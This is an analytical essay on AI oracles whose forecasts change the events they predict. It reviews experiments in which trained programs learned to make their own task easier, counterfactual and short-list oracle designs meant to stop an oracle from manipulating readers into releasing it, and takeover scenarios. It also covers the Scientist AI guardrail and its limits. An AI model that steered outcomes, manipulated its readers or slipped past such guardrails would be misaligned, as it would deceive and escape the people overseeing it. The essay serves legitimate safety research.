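A sceptic can reasonably object that most predictions have far less influence. The earlier rough estimate for investors who raise their spending once gave a slope of 0.015, which limits the miss to three quarters of a percentage point. If the slope stays below 1 everywhere, there is also only one fixed point, so the oracle has only one honest answer. The incentive to misreport shrinks faster than the miss, roughly with the square of the slope. If the honest answer is 0.3 and the slope is 0.015, the best misreport lowers the expected error by about 0.00001, from 0.21. An oracle that learned from trial and error would need an enormous number of outcomes to detect such a small gain.

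This reply is good when the forecast is one published number among many. It is weaker when the oracle's user has already decided to follow its advice, as in the hospital, where one point of predicted risk can change what the hospital does. The reply also assumes that the answer is only a number, but an oracle that explains its forecast in a page of text has many more ways to affect the reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it.

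### Does training reward influence?

The third premise is more doubtful, because developers usually train predictors on past events, such as elections, which an answer given in training can't change. A commenter on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* made this objection to arguments that start by imagining a scheming agent in a box with orders to predict. Someone replied that the model that best fits varied data might itself be a "consequentialist", a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

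A related exchange appears in *Can't we avoid this just by being careful about credit assignment?*. If nobody reads a prediction until the event has happened, the prediction can't influence the result used to train the model, so training doesn't reward self-fulfilling answers. Counterfactual oracles rest on the same idea. The commenter adds that a superintelligent model might still work out that such answers exist without having encountered one in training.

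A model trained only on historical data seems likely to be able to work out that it can now influence outcomes. It might not act on that knowledge, since nothing in its training would have favoured doing so. Hudson lists this case among four ways that steering could arise without anyone training for it directly. The others are a model that searches for high-scoring answers, selection between whole models (by training methods or by the market), and some future way of building powerful models without gradually adjusting their parameters. The case of a model trained only on the past seems the most speculative of the four.

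Even if developers do train an oracle on events it has influenced, the usual method gives it no incentive to steer them. Supervised learning treats the outcome that occurred as fixed and calculates how a small change in the model would have changed its error on that outcome. In the running example, it uses only the first part of the rate above, 2(*p* − *g*(*p*)), and leaves out the effect of the answer on the event. If the answer starts at 0, the updates raise it until it reaches the honest answer of 0.4.

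Reinforcement learning can work differently, because it makes an answer more likely if a good score followed, even if the answer earned that score by changing the outcome. If developers trained an oracle this way on live questions, both parts of the rate would count, and training would push the answer in the running example towards 0. Whether the third premise is true therefore depends on the training method. It is false during training on past events but may be true during training on live ones.

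### Programs that learned to make their own task easier

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how the training method affects this. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected squared error in that round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The program can therefore reduce its error in the next round by making a worse prediction in the current one. Programs trained by ordinary gradient descent, which reduces the error on the current round, almost never did this.

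Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Many programs learn in parallel, and at regular intervals the method replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring formula stayed the same, but programs that happened to make their own future rounds easier had lower errors, so they were more likely to be copied. Large populations often ended up making the bad prediction reliably, as if on purpose. Larger populations and more frequent copying both led to more failures.

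A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. By cooperating, it loses half a point now and gains a whole point in the next round. The program was meant to consider only the current round, in which case it should always defect. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, even though it involved no copying and was set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Q-learning usually repeats its last move, so many of the defections it learned from followed another defection, when scores are lower. This made defecting look worse than it was.

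The third experiment simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less often. Population-based training made the site's predictions of clicks more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests and drove some types of reader away faster. In many runs only one type was left after a few hundred rounds. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among the better predictors, and it caused less among programs that were less than 60% accurate.

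Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of influence into all three environments, so their results don't show how often real systems can influence their data. The results show that a developer can create an incentive to influence the data by changing only how she trains or selects models. Developers do something similar when they release several versions of a product and keep the one that performs best. If they chose an oracle this way, the comparison would include how each version's answers affected events.

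As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the programs through separate copies of the environment, so a program that made the next round easier helped whichever program took its place. This reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in the first two tests, although with ten programs and copying after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work well on the simulated news site. It would also be hard to use with an oracle that forecasts AI progress, because its answers affect the real world, which has no copies.

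These experiments also bear on the fourth premise, that the system can find the answers that score best. The programs were tiny and didn't understand the trick they used. Selection found it for them, which was easier because the trick had a single threshold and improved scores in the next round. In the real world, where effects are small and slow, selection would probably find much less. But a very capable oracle wouldn't need selection. To give an honest answer about an event it influences, it must already know how people will react to each possible answer. That knowledge is also enough to find the best-scoring answer, so the ability that makes such an oracle useful also satisfies the fourth premise.

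### Training that ignores the answer's effect

Developers could deliberately leave the answer's effect on the event out of training, as ordinary supervised learning may already do. They would use a stop-gradient, which means calculating each update as if the event's probability were constant, even when they have a model of how the answer changes it. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that this leads to honest answers. With a strictly proper score, the updates stop only where the answer *p* equals *g*(*p*), the event's probability given that answer, so any answer training settles on is a fixed point.

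Oesterheld and colleagues point out that repeated retraining and no-regret learning can have the same effect. A prediction market also ends up near a fixed point if no trader has much weight. All of these methods hold the event's probability fixed while the forecaster chooses the best forecast for that probability.

These methods need certain conditions to settle on an answer, and they can't produce an honest prediction for the hospital, because none exists. When there are several fixed points, the result depends on accidents such as the starting value. In the case with fixed points at 0.5 and 0.95, the oracle wouldn't favor 0.95 for being more predictable, but it might still end there by chance, with the same consequences for the world. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an oracle only for questions that have a single, desirable fixed point, which requires someone other than the oracle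 to know roughly how people will react.

A stop-gradient also can't prevent people from drifting towards predictable behaviour if they follow the oracle's predictions. Suppose a man asks an oracle every morning what he will do that day, and usually does it when the answer is clear enough to follow. At first the oracle predicts his ordinary habits. His days then become more regular, the next predictions become more confident, and he follows them more closely. He becomes easier to predict even though no single update rewards the oracle for changing him.

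Stop-gradients affect only the updates during training. If a company trains ten oracles with stop-gradients and keeps the one with the best record on live questions, it reintroduces the kind of selection that population-based training uses.

### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask what will happen under each possible decision. A hospital could ask for the patient's risk with and without extra care, and then choose. If the question describes the decision in enough detail, the prediction has no further effect once the hospital has decided. But the predictions still affect which decision the hospital makes.

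Under squared error, a predictor that honestly reports a risk of 20% with care and 90% without has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, because the doctors give the care. If it instead claims that the risk with care is 95%, the doctors withhold it. Only the true prediction of 90% is then tested, so the expected error falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the lie goes undetected. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. With a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets a decision maker always pick the option she would prefer if she knew the truth.

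*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no predictions in a model that includes audits. Hudson instead adds a second predictor. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the two scores always sum to zero. For each option, the hospital takes the more favourable of the two predictions, then chooses the option that looks best.

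If both predictors give the same false prediction about care, the doctors withhold care, and each predictor scores zero because they are equally accurate. If one switches to the true prediction of 20% with care, the hospital gives care. The honest predictor then has an expected error of 0.16 and the other has one of about 0.72, so the honest predictor gains 0.56. Overstating the benefits of a bad option fails in a similar way, because the other predictor can report the truth without changing the decision and score higher. When both are honest, neither gains by moving the hospital towards a more predictable option, since that would reduce the other's expected error by just as much.

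Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker chooses the option she truly prefers. The proof extends to more than two predictors when each is scored against the average of the others. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can guarantee this choice. Developers are therefore unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

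The theorem's assumptions are demanding. All the predictors must know the true probabilities. If one knows something the others don't, the argument that they will correct each other no longer holds as it stands. The options must also be specific. If a diner asks which restaurant she would enjoy without saying what she will order, a predictor can still influence her choice of dish. The decision maker can handle a long list of detailed options by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking which half to keep, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options. But the basic rule gives predictors only a weak reason to be honest about options that nobody chooses, so readers should be careful about relying on predictions for those options.

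Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker acted on a model's predictions, and the training deliberately included the effect of those predictions on its choice. Without competition, the model's accuracy over all eight actions first rose and then fell sharply. The model became more accurate only about the actions it steered the decision maker towards, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, overall accuracy and the decision maker's results kept rising.

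A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Training a model against an exact copy of itself removed the steering about as well as training that ignored the effect of its predictions. Training on two slightly different predictions from the same model worked faster and more completely. Hudson suggests that the small differences helped because the more accurate prediction could then score better if the decision maker chose the action it was about.

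## Predictions made as if nobody would read them

An oracle can profit from influencing events only if its score depends on events that its answer has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed to break that link by sometimes hiding the answer from everyone and scoring the oracle only on those occasions. They called this design a counterfactual oracle. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question that a machine can check later, such as what a company's share price will be in three months.
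2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether anyone will read the answer.
3. Usually the draw lets the answer through. The oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer for good, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system stores the answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule.

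Suppose the draw hides 1% of answers in the small example. With no announcement the capability has a probability of 0.3, so an oracle that answers *p* has an expected penalty, under squared error, of

0.01 × [0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*²].

This penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.3, and the factor of 0.01 shrinks it without moving the minimum. Announcing 0 would score best if people read the prediction, but it gains nothing here because only unread predictions are scored.

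Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed a worst-case oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, would gain the highest possible reward by escaping, and has at least one message that would get its readers to release it. Even so, that message earns it nothing, because the oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its message and has already received a reward of zero when someone does. The argument holds only if the oracle cares about nothing except its reward for the current question and can't tamper with the draw or the scoring.

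The design can handle more than single numbers. One could ask the oracle for the most likely year of arrival and its probability *o*, and give it a reward of 2*o* − *o*² if the capability arrives in that year and −*o*² if it doesn't. If the year's true probability is *q*, the oracle maximizes its average reward by reporting *q*. That average is *q*², so the oracle also does best to name the most likely year. But somebody has to be able to determine the outcome after an erasure. For example, an answer about whether a treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when they haven't seen the answer.

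### The missing arrow

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents such designs as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the diagram for an ordinary image classifier, the label it gives and the true label each have an arrow to its reward. No arrow runs from the label it gives to the true one, because labelling a picture doesn't change what it shows.

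If users trade on a share-price predictor's answers, its causal diagram needs one more arrow, from the answer to the state of the world. The predictor can then raise its reward either by predicting the world more accurately or by changing the world to make it easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues imagine a predictor that says a share will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company goes bankrupt and the predictor receives the full reward.

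The causal diagram for the counterfactual oracle includes two versions of the world, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the answer and the version in which nobody reads it, so the oracle has no incentive to change events. Its answer may still change them, which the diagram represents with an arrow from the answer to the actual world.

Omitting an arrow from a diagram doesn't remove the influence from the actual system. In the online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant objected that the design only moves the difficulty, since someone must now build a scoring system that a superintelligence can't subvert. Another answered that a program that only measures the distance between a stored answer and a stored outcome gives the superintelligence little to attack. That seems a fair reply when the answer is a number, but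 the program must get the outcome from a source such as a news feed, which is easier to corrupt than the subtraction itself.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, the company's profit becomes

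0.7 × (profit if unread) + 0.6 × (prediction).

The network learned only from erasures. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. The table uses the paper's formula to show why.

| Profit if unread | Oracle's answer | Profit once people read it | Prediction that would survive being read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
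| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each actual value is 30% higher than the published answer. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the mean squared error settles at about 19, and further training does not reduce it.

The answers rank the companies correctly, which may be all an investor needs. But the experiment provides no evidence about safety, because a network this simple could not have manipulated anyone under any scoring scheme.

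### A right answer about the wrong world

In the small example, the counterfactual oracle answers 0.3, which is correct if nobody reads the answer. Once people have read it, the probability is 0.35. Heitzig considers this a basic flaw because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false from the moment they ask.

The error can be larger, and it can do damage. Heitzig's startup has a 40% chance of success if nobody makes a forecast, so a counterfactual oracle would answer 40%. That answer would discourage investors and staff enough to lower the chance to about 31%, even though the oracle has no motive to hurt the startup.

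Readers could try to correct the answer themselves. One who knows the reaction function can replace 0.3 with 0.35, and she will be right if she is the only one to do so. If everyone makes the correction, the probability moves again, and further corrections lead to 0.4, the fixed point that the design was meant to avoid having to find. (Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and to report a range when several numbers would be correct.)

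How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. With the earlier rough estimate of 0.015 for the slope, changing the announcement from 0 to 1 shifts the outcome by only 1.5 percentage points. The counterfactual answer can't be off by more than that, unless silence has an effect that announcements don't.

### Warnings

When a prediction serves as a warning, people often want to know what would happen if nobody read it. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want predictions that help prevent the outcomes they describe. The 2014 Ebola forecast was useful in this way.

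Hudson's hospital, where extra care cuts a patient's risk of death from 90% to 20%, is a good test because no prediction there stays accurate once the doctors see it. Suppose the doctors withhold the care when they see no prediction, as they do when the predicted risk is low. A counterfactual oracle then answers 90%, the doctors give the care, and the risk falls to 20%. The answer is 70 percentage points above the actual risk, but it gives the doctors the information they need, which is the risk without extra care.

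The oracle learns to give such a good answer from patients whose predictions are hidden, and those patients miss the extra care. If the draw hides 1% of predictions, this happens to ten out of every 1,000 patients like this one, and about nine of those ten die instead of two. The hospital could stop hiding predictions once the oracle is accurate, but it would then have no way to check whether the oracle stays accurate as patients and treatments change.

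It would be absurd to train the oracle on catastrophic AI accidents, since it is rewarded for a warning only when nobody has seen it and could act on it. The oracle would have to learn from small accidents, and its users would have to hope that the lessons carry over to large ones. The design is therefore best suited to warning of frequent, mild harms.

### Learning from answers that nobody read

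Even where erasures are harmless, the oracle needs many of them. To estimate the frequency of an event that happens about 30% of the time, with a standard error of five percentage points, it needs 84 outcomes from cases where nobody read its prediction. If 1% of predictions are erased, that requires 8,400 similar questions.

The zeros can make this worse. A participant in *problems with counterfactual oracles* pointed out that a simple learning program would receive about 99 zeros, whatever it answered, for every real score, and might learn that its answers don't affect its score. Another suggested leaving the published answers out of training, which removes the misleading zeros but leaves real scores just as scarce.

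A more practical plan is to train the oracle on past events first and use erasures to keep it up to date. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design in nearly these terms. Training episodes are selected at random after the oracle has answered, so it can't tell which answers will count and behave well only on those. But the post also warns that training may not produce a system that aims at the score, since a system with some other aim could have scored just as well so far. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go further and train only on a fixed dataset, so they need no erasures.

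In Holtman's own design, the erasures happen only in a model, so the hospital would never have to hide a prediction from its doctors. The system learns a model of the real world from everything it has observed. It then builds a second model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world and displays that answer in the real world.

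The drawback is that the system must predict how people respond to a blank screen without ever having observed them do so. In the small example, a system could learn the whole line 0.2 + 0.5*p* from published forecasts and still not know the baseline, because the line only describes what happens when a forecast is announced. (Silence happens to have the same effect as announcing 0.2, but the system couldn't learn that from published forecasts.) Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people had received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them nothing about the present one. This may be hard to arrange for AI forecasts, since a reader who sees a forecast about coding will probably draw conclusions about robotics too.

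### What an unread answer gives away

Instead of using this setup, one might ask a language model what happens in a world where everyone ignores its answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains why this could go badly. People seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the model may infer an unusual reason, such as a deceptive AI having already taken over. Its users would then read a prediction of what that AI would write.

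The effect can be strong. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a takeover, and predicts that people would certainly ignore its answer if one happened and would otherwise ignore it 1 time in 10,000. Given that people ignore the answer, the probability of a takeover is then about 91%.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator produces a preset result. If that happens 1% of the time, an ignored answer is no longer so unusual. The probability of a takeover falls to 9% if the deceptive AI could rig the generator to hide the answer, and to the original 0.1% if it couldn't. A quantum generator would be hard to rig, but the model also has to infer that the number really came from one.

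People also draw conclusions from silence. If a well-known forecaster promises a number for Monday and publishes nothing, some people will guess that the number was frightening. Using a public lottery to decide whether to publish avoids this, provided everyone knows the draw had nothing to do with the number.

### Other oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

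In the small example this nearly undoes the design. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, each with its own 1% draw, and people who miss one answer read the other and react to it as usual. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people have almost always read the second's. If both give the same answer *p*, it has to satisfy

*p* = 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.5*p*) + 0.01 × 0.3,

so *p* is about 0.398. The oracles have ended up almost exactly at the fixed point of 0.4, although each was supposed to answer as if nobody would hear a forecast. If one draw hid both answers together, they would go back to 0.3.

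If a question has several fixed points, two oracles in this position could settle on a bad one by accident. A commenter on the post about random training episodes expected such oracles to learn from one another and eventually make manipulative predictions. That seems too strong, because neither oracle is scored on its own influence, so neither moves towards 0.

Sharing a draw might not be enough if other AI systems can guess the hidden answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives a generally pessimistic assessment of asking models to assume that people ignore their answers, and concludes that the predictor probably has to imagine a world with no powerful AI. Imagining such a world is useless for questions about AI timelines, because it removes the AI those questions are about.

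An oracle that optimized for the scores of its later versions would cause a similar problem, because it could use its published answers to make their questions easier.

### A short list of answers

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, people read every answer and there are no erasures, but the oracle must choose from a short list of answers that people have checked in advance. In the simplest case, the list is "yes" and "no". An oracle that can give only a one-word answer will find it hard to persuade people to release it.

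The list has to stay short, and splitting a question between oracles can remove the protection a short list gives. Suppose five bits, enough for 32 messages, is the most anyone trusts an oracle with, and a question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply five of the ten bits needed. But if nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, the two halves could together form a message that gets both oracles released.

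A short list of allowed answers also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling ones. Suppose an oracle may only name the most profitable of the 26 companies, and being named adds 5 to a company's profit. Any of the top five companies will then come first if named, so the oracle has five correct answers to choose from. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best, which would be true here if being named added only 0.5.

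The design is better at giving advice that people can test. A funder could ask which research project on a list is most promising, fund that project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The funder's judgement can be entirely subjective, though it would be wise not to tell the judges which project the oracle chose.

### "The date if this forecast were not published"

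A human forecaster can ask herself the counterfactual oracle's question. When would the capability arrive if nobody read her forecast?

If a forecaster imagines only her own forecast disappearing, her answer will be almost the same as her ordinary forecast, because readers still have Metaculus, the AI Futures Project and Demis Hassabis. If she imagines that *all* public forecasts disappear, she has to guess what investors and ministers would have believed instead. She also has to decide when they disappeared, since a data centre that a company built because of a forecast in 2024 is still running in 2026. This version of the question is more interesting, but she can't answer it well because nobody has evidence about such a world.

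A forecasting site could test the modest version by hiding its forecasts on a random selection of questions until those questions are settled. If events forecast at 30% happened 35% of the time when the forecast was published and 30% of the time when it was hidden, the site would need about 1,400 questions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would measure the average effect of publishing, but not the effect on the arrival of any one capability.

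Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown, as the AI Futures Project's now do, resemble counterfactual forecasts, but they exclude only one reaction that readers might have. They still include the others, such as any rush to build AI sooner. Hudson points out that conditioning on people's reaction removes a prediction's influence, because the influence works through that reaction. For an AI timeline, the reaction would have to include spending, hiring and racing as well as slowdowns.

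The other difference is that erasures happen at random, while slowdowns have causes. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the capability has a 90% chance of arriving by the date unless governments stop it first, which they do half the time. If it is slow, the capability has a 10% chance of arriving and nobody intervenes. Among the cases with no slowdown, the capability arrives about 37% of the time. If nobody would ever slow progress down, it would arrive 50% of the time. The first number is lower because the slowdowns in this example remove only fast cases.

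The AI Futures Project makes its forecast on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which suggests that the project means the second number. But a scorer who waits to see whether a slowdown happens, and scores the forecast only if none does, is checking the first number. A forecaster can prevent some of this confusion by also publishing her probability of a slowdown, which is 25% in this example. The overall probability that the capability arrives by the date is then 27.5%, which is the number most people planning for it need.

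## Predictors with no stake in the outcome, and answers given as ranges

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but people usually want to know what will happen after they read it. Two proposals from 2026 address that question. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues want to train a predictor that has no reason to favour one outcome over another. Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, wants an oracle to have no choice about which answer it gives.

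### The Scientist AI

Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025 and are developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. The main part of the Scientist AI is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true.

Here, the correct answer to "how likely is *y*, given *x*?" is *P*(*y* | *x*, *D*), where *D* is a fixed dataset. *P* starts as a prior that gives some probability to every possible account of how the world works, with more for shorter accounts. The data then shift probability towards the accounts that explain them best. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only if the Predictor's answers match these probabilities on every question. Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly, so a real Predictor would only approximate them, and the probabilities themselves can be wrong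 if the data are misleading. An answer is "honest" in this sense if it depends on the prior and the data, and not on the effects of giving it.

An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so it picks up people's errors and the ways they use language to get what they want. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the data before training so that measurements, program outputs and proven theorems appear as plain facts, while nearly everything else appears as a record that a certain person claimed something at a certain time. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained on the raw text would tend to repeat it, but one trained on the rewritten data would mainly learn more about the people who write such things.

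To explain such a record, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim is true. If many people write that AGI will arrive by 2028, the Predictor has to estimate how likely it is that they are right and how likely it is that they are saying so to raise money. Users can then ask about the date itself rather than what a well-informed person would say.

This may not work as well as LawZero hopes, because most of what people want to know about politics or business appears in the data only as claims. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor can apply the distinction between facts and claims to subjects where it has seen few plain facts. They treat this assumption as something to test, for example by checking whether its answers stay consistent under paraphrase and translation.

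### Training with no feedback from the answers

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that a footballer who predicts his own team will lose can make sure he is right by playing badly. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any incentive for a Predictor to make its own predictions come true. Nothing in the training may reward, penalize, rank or select a Predictor for the actual or expected effects of its answers.

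This rule forbids reinforcement learning on live questions, and it also forbids a developer from choosing between trained Predictors by how they performed after release. Events that follow a released answer may enter a later dataset, but only as ordinary records. A company would find this rule hard to keep, because dropping a version after customers complain about its forecasts is selecting on consequences.

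Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, which they illustrate with a counter that moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. Every announcement in that range is therefore a fixed point, and the Predictor could steer the counter without ever being wrong. It could bring the counter to +10 by announcing 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above.

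The mathematical rule requires that if two mirror-image futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them leaves the answers unchanged. A Predictor that announces 75% at +5 then has to announce 25% at −5, which pushes the counter towards −10, so it can't steer to +10 from both sides. It can still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Few real events have an exact mirror image, so it is unclear how much protection the rule gives outside such examples. Bengio and colleagues admit that the rule is hard to check from a model's answers, and they leave its exact relation to the plain-language rule for later work.

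### When the answer changes the event

The Predictor still has to forecast the effects of its own answers, and it can err by treating an answer as evidence. From the fact that it answered 0.8, it may infer that it had good reasons to and that the capability was already close. Bengio and colleagues therefore have it treat a released answer as an intervention, as if someone had set the answer to 0.8 from outside. The answer may then change its forecast of what happens next but not its estimates about the past.

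In the small example, the Predictor answers the question "if the released answer were *q*, how likely would the capability be?" for each possible value of *q*, instead of settling on one public forecast. For each value, the only correct reply is 0.2 + 0.5*q*, so the Predictor has no choice about what to answer.

Separate code around the Predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for an answer *q* that satisfies the consistency condition

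*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(released answer = *q*)),

where *Q* is the Predictor's probability and "do" marks an intervention. This is the fixed-point condition again, with the Predictor's estimate of the reaction in place of the real one. The only solution in the small example is 0.4.

If several answers pass, the Scaffold chooses by rules that people wrote in advance and can audit. These rules can conflict. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, predicting a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that prediction correct. Bengio and colleagues allow a rule that prefers the answer with the least predicted harm, which would be 10%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, in a footnote, choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the probability nearest one half, the Scaffold would announce 60%, and a run would be six times as likely as under the least-harm rule.

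If no answer passes, the Scaffold may release the closest one. This works badly in Hudson's hospital example, where no single prediction stays correct. The closest answer there is 70%, which an oracle scored on squared error would also give, and it keeps patients from getting the extra care. A rule that prioritized preventing harm would release a higher number and save most of them, but with a much larger error.

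The Scaffold also has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have named, compared with releasing nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% probability that telling the user would lead to harm, so the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

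### The safety bound

The guardrail relies on the Predictor's estimates of harm, so it could fail if the Predictor underestimated harm in certain cases. Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor.

They measure harm in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 adds about 2.3. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a chosen limit, again compared with releasing nothing. Now sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, and define two numbers:

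- *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, among networks whose parameters are still random. The paper's symbol for it is *R* with the subscript "shell".
- *C* is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share, in any band and at any step. Its subscript in the paper is "bad".

Then, at every step of training,

probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ *C* × *R*.

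The proof is that in each band the dangerous share starts at *R* or less and training multiplies it by at most *C*, so it never exceeds *C* × *R*. Since that holds in every band, it also holds overall. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no information.

The argument around the theorem needs further assumptions. Training must be consequence-invariant, which is the main reason to expect a small *C*, and no one can have chosen the prior or the data to bring about a particular outcome. The harm must require many coordinated errors. Even a perfect Predictor must also be safe behind the guardrail over its whole period of use, which doesn't follow from each release being safe. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 and the effects add up, a risk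 of one in a million becomes about 2%.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, attacks through malicious questions, interactions among several Predictors, or agents built from a Predictor. The last omission matters because Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such an agent is the next step in the research. The agent would ask the Predictor how likely each action is to achieve a goal safely, then take the best one.

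In *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critic of the 2025 proposal raised the related worry that the honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a plan that includes building an agent to do it. The guardrail could block such a plan only if the Predictor recognized the danger and the designers had named that kind of harm. The critic also argued that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts. This seems too strong, since the data would include results from many experiments people have already run.

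### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues support the rarity assumption with the example of a mental health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, the chatbot might need to get 100 risky messages per user past the guardrail, so the Predictor would have to misjudge 10,000 messages in the same direction. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

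That number is so small mainly because it treats the errors as independent, which the theorem doesn't assume and which seems unlikely. A network that has failed to learn how slow manipulation works will probably misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band have failed to learn this, *R* is close to 1%, whereas five independent errors at 1% each would make it one in ten billion. *R* therefore depends on how many *separate* things have to go wrong, which may be few for many harms.

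A Predictor can have a blind spot of this kind without any hidden goal, and it would still meet the definition of dangerous, which depends on its effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the errors behind them change the loss very little. They therefore want training to include plenty of questions about harm, so that such a blind spot raises the loss. That would help mostly by making the Predictor more accurate about harm. It wouldn't show that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with the same loss.

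*R* is also hard to measure. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so nobody could collect a sample of random networks with a low loss and count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for dangerous Predictors with similar losses, for instance by having people try to construct them. Finding many would show that the assumption is wrong, but if the search finds none, the dangerous ones may be rare or the search may have been poor.

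### Does training concentrate on them?

Bengio argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small part of the space of all predictors. Rarity alone isn't very reassuring, because networks that can forecast anything well are rare too, and training finds them because the loss falls as the forecasts improve. The stronger part of the argument is that consequence-invariant training has no comparable signal that leads to dangerous networks.

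Krueger and colleagues' experiments with small programs give this some support, since steering was rare unless the training method favoured it. But they tested only the effect of adding or removing a direct reward for influence.

*C* also has to cover accidental concentration. Among networks with a given loss, gradient descent tends to reach some kinds much more often than others, and those kinds could happen to include more of the dangerous networks. For example, if the simplest way to explain human writing is to ignore slow manipulation, training may repeatedly produce networks with that blind spot without any reward for causing harm.

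Bengio and colleagues propose testing this by taking networks with about the same loss, labeling some of them dangerous by a stand-in measure, and checking whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predicts the label. If it did, *C* could be large. The experiment is practical, and a good result on a small model would be useful, though it wouldn't settle the question for a large one.

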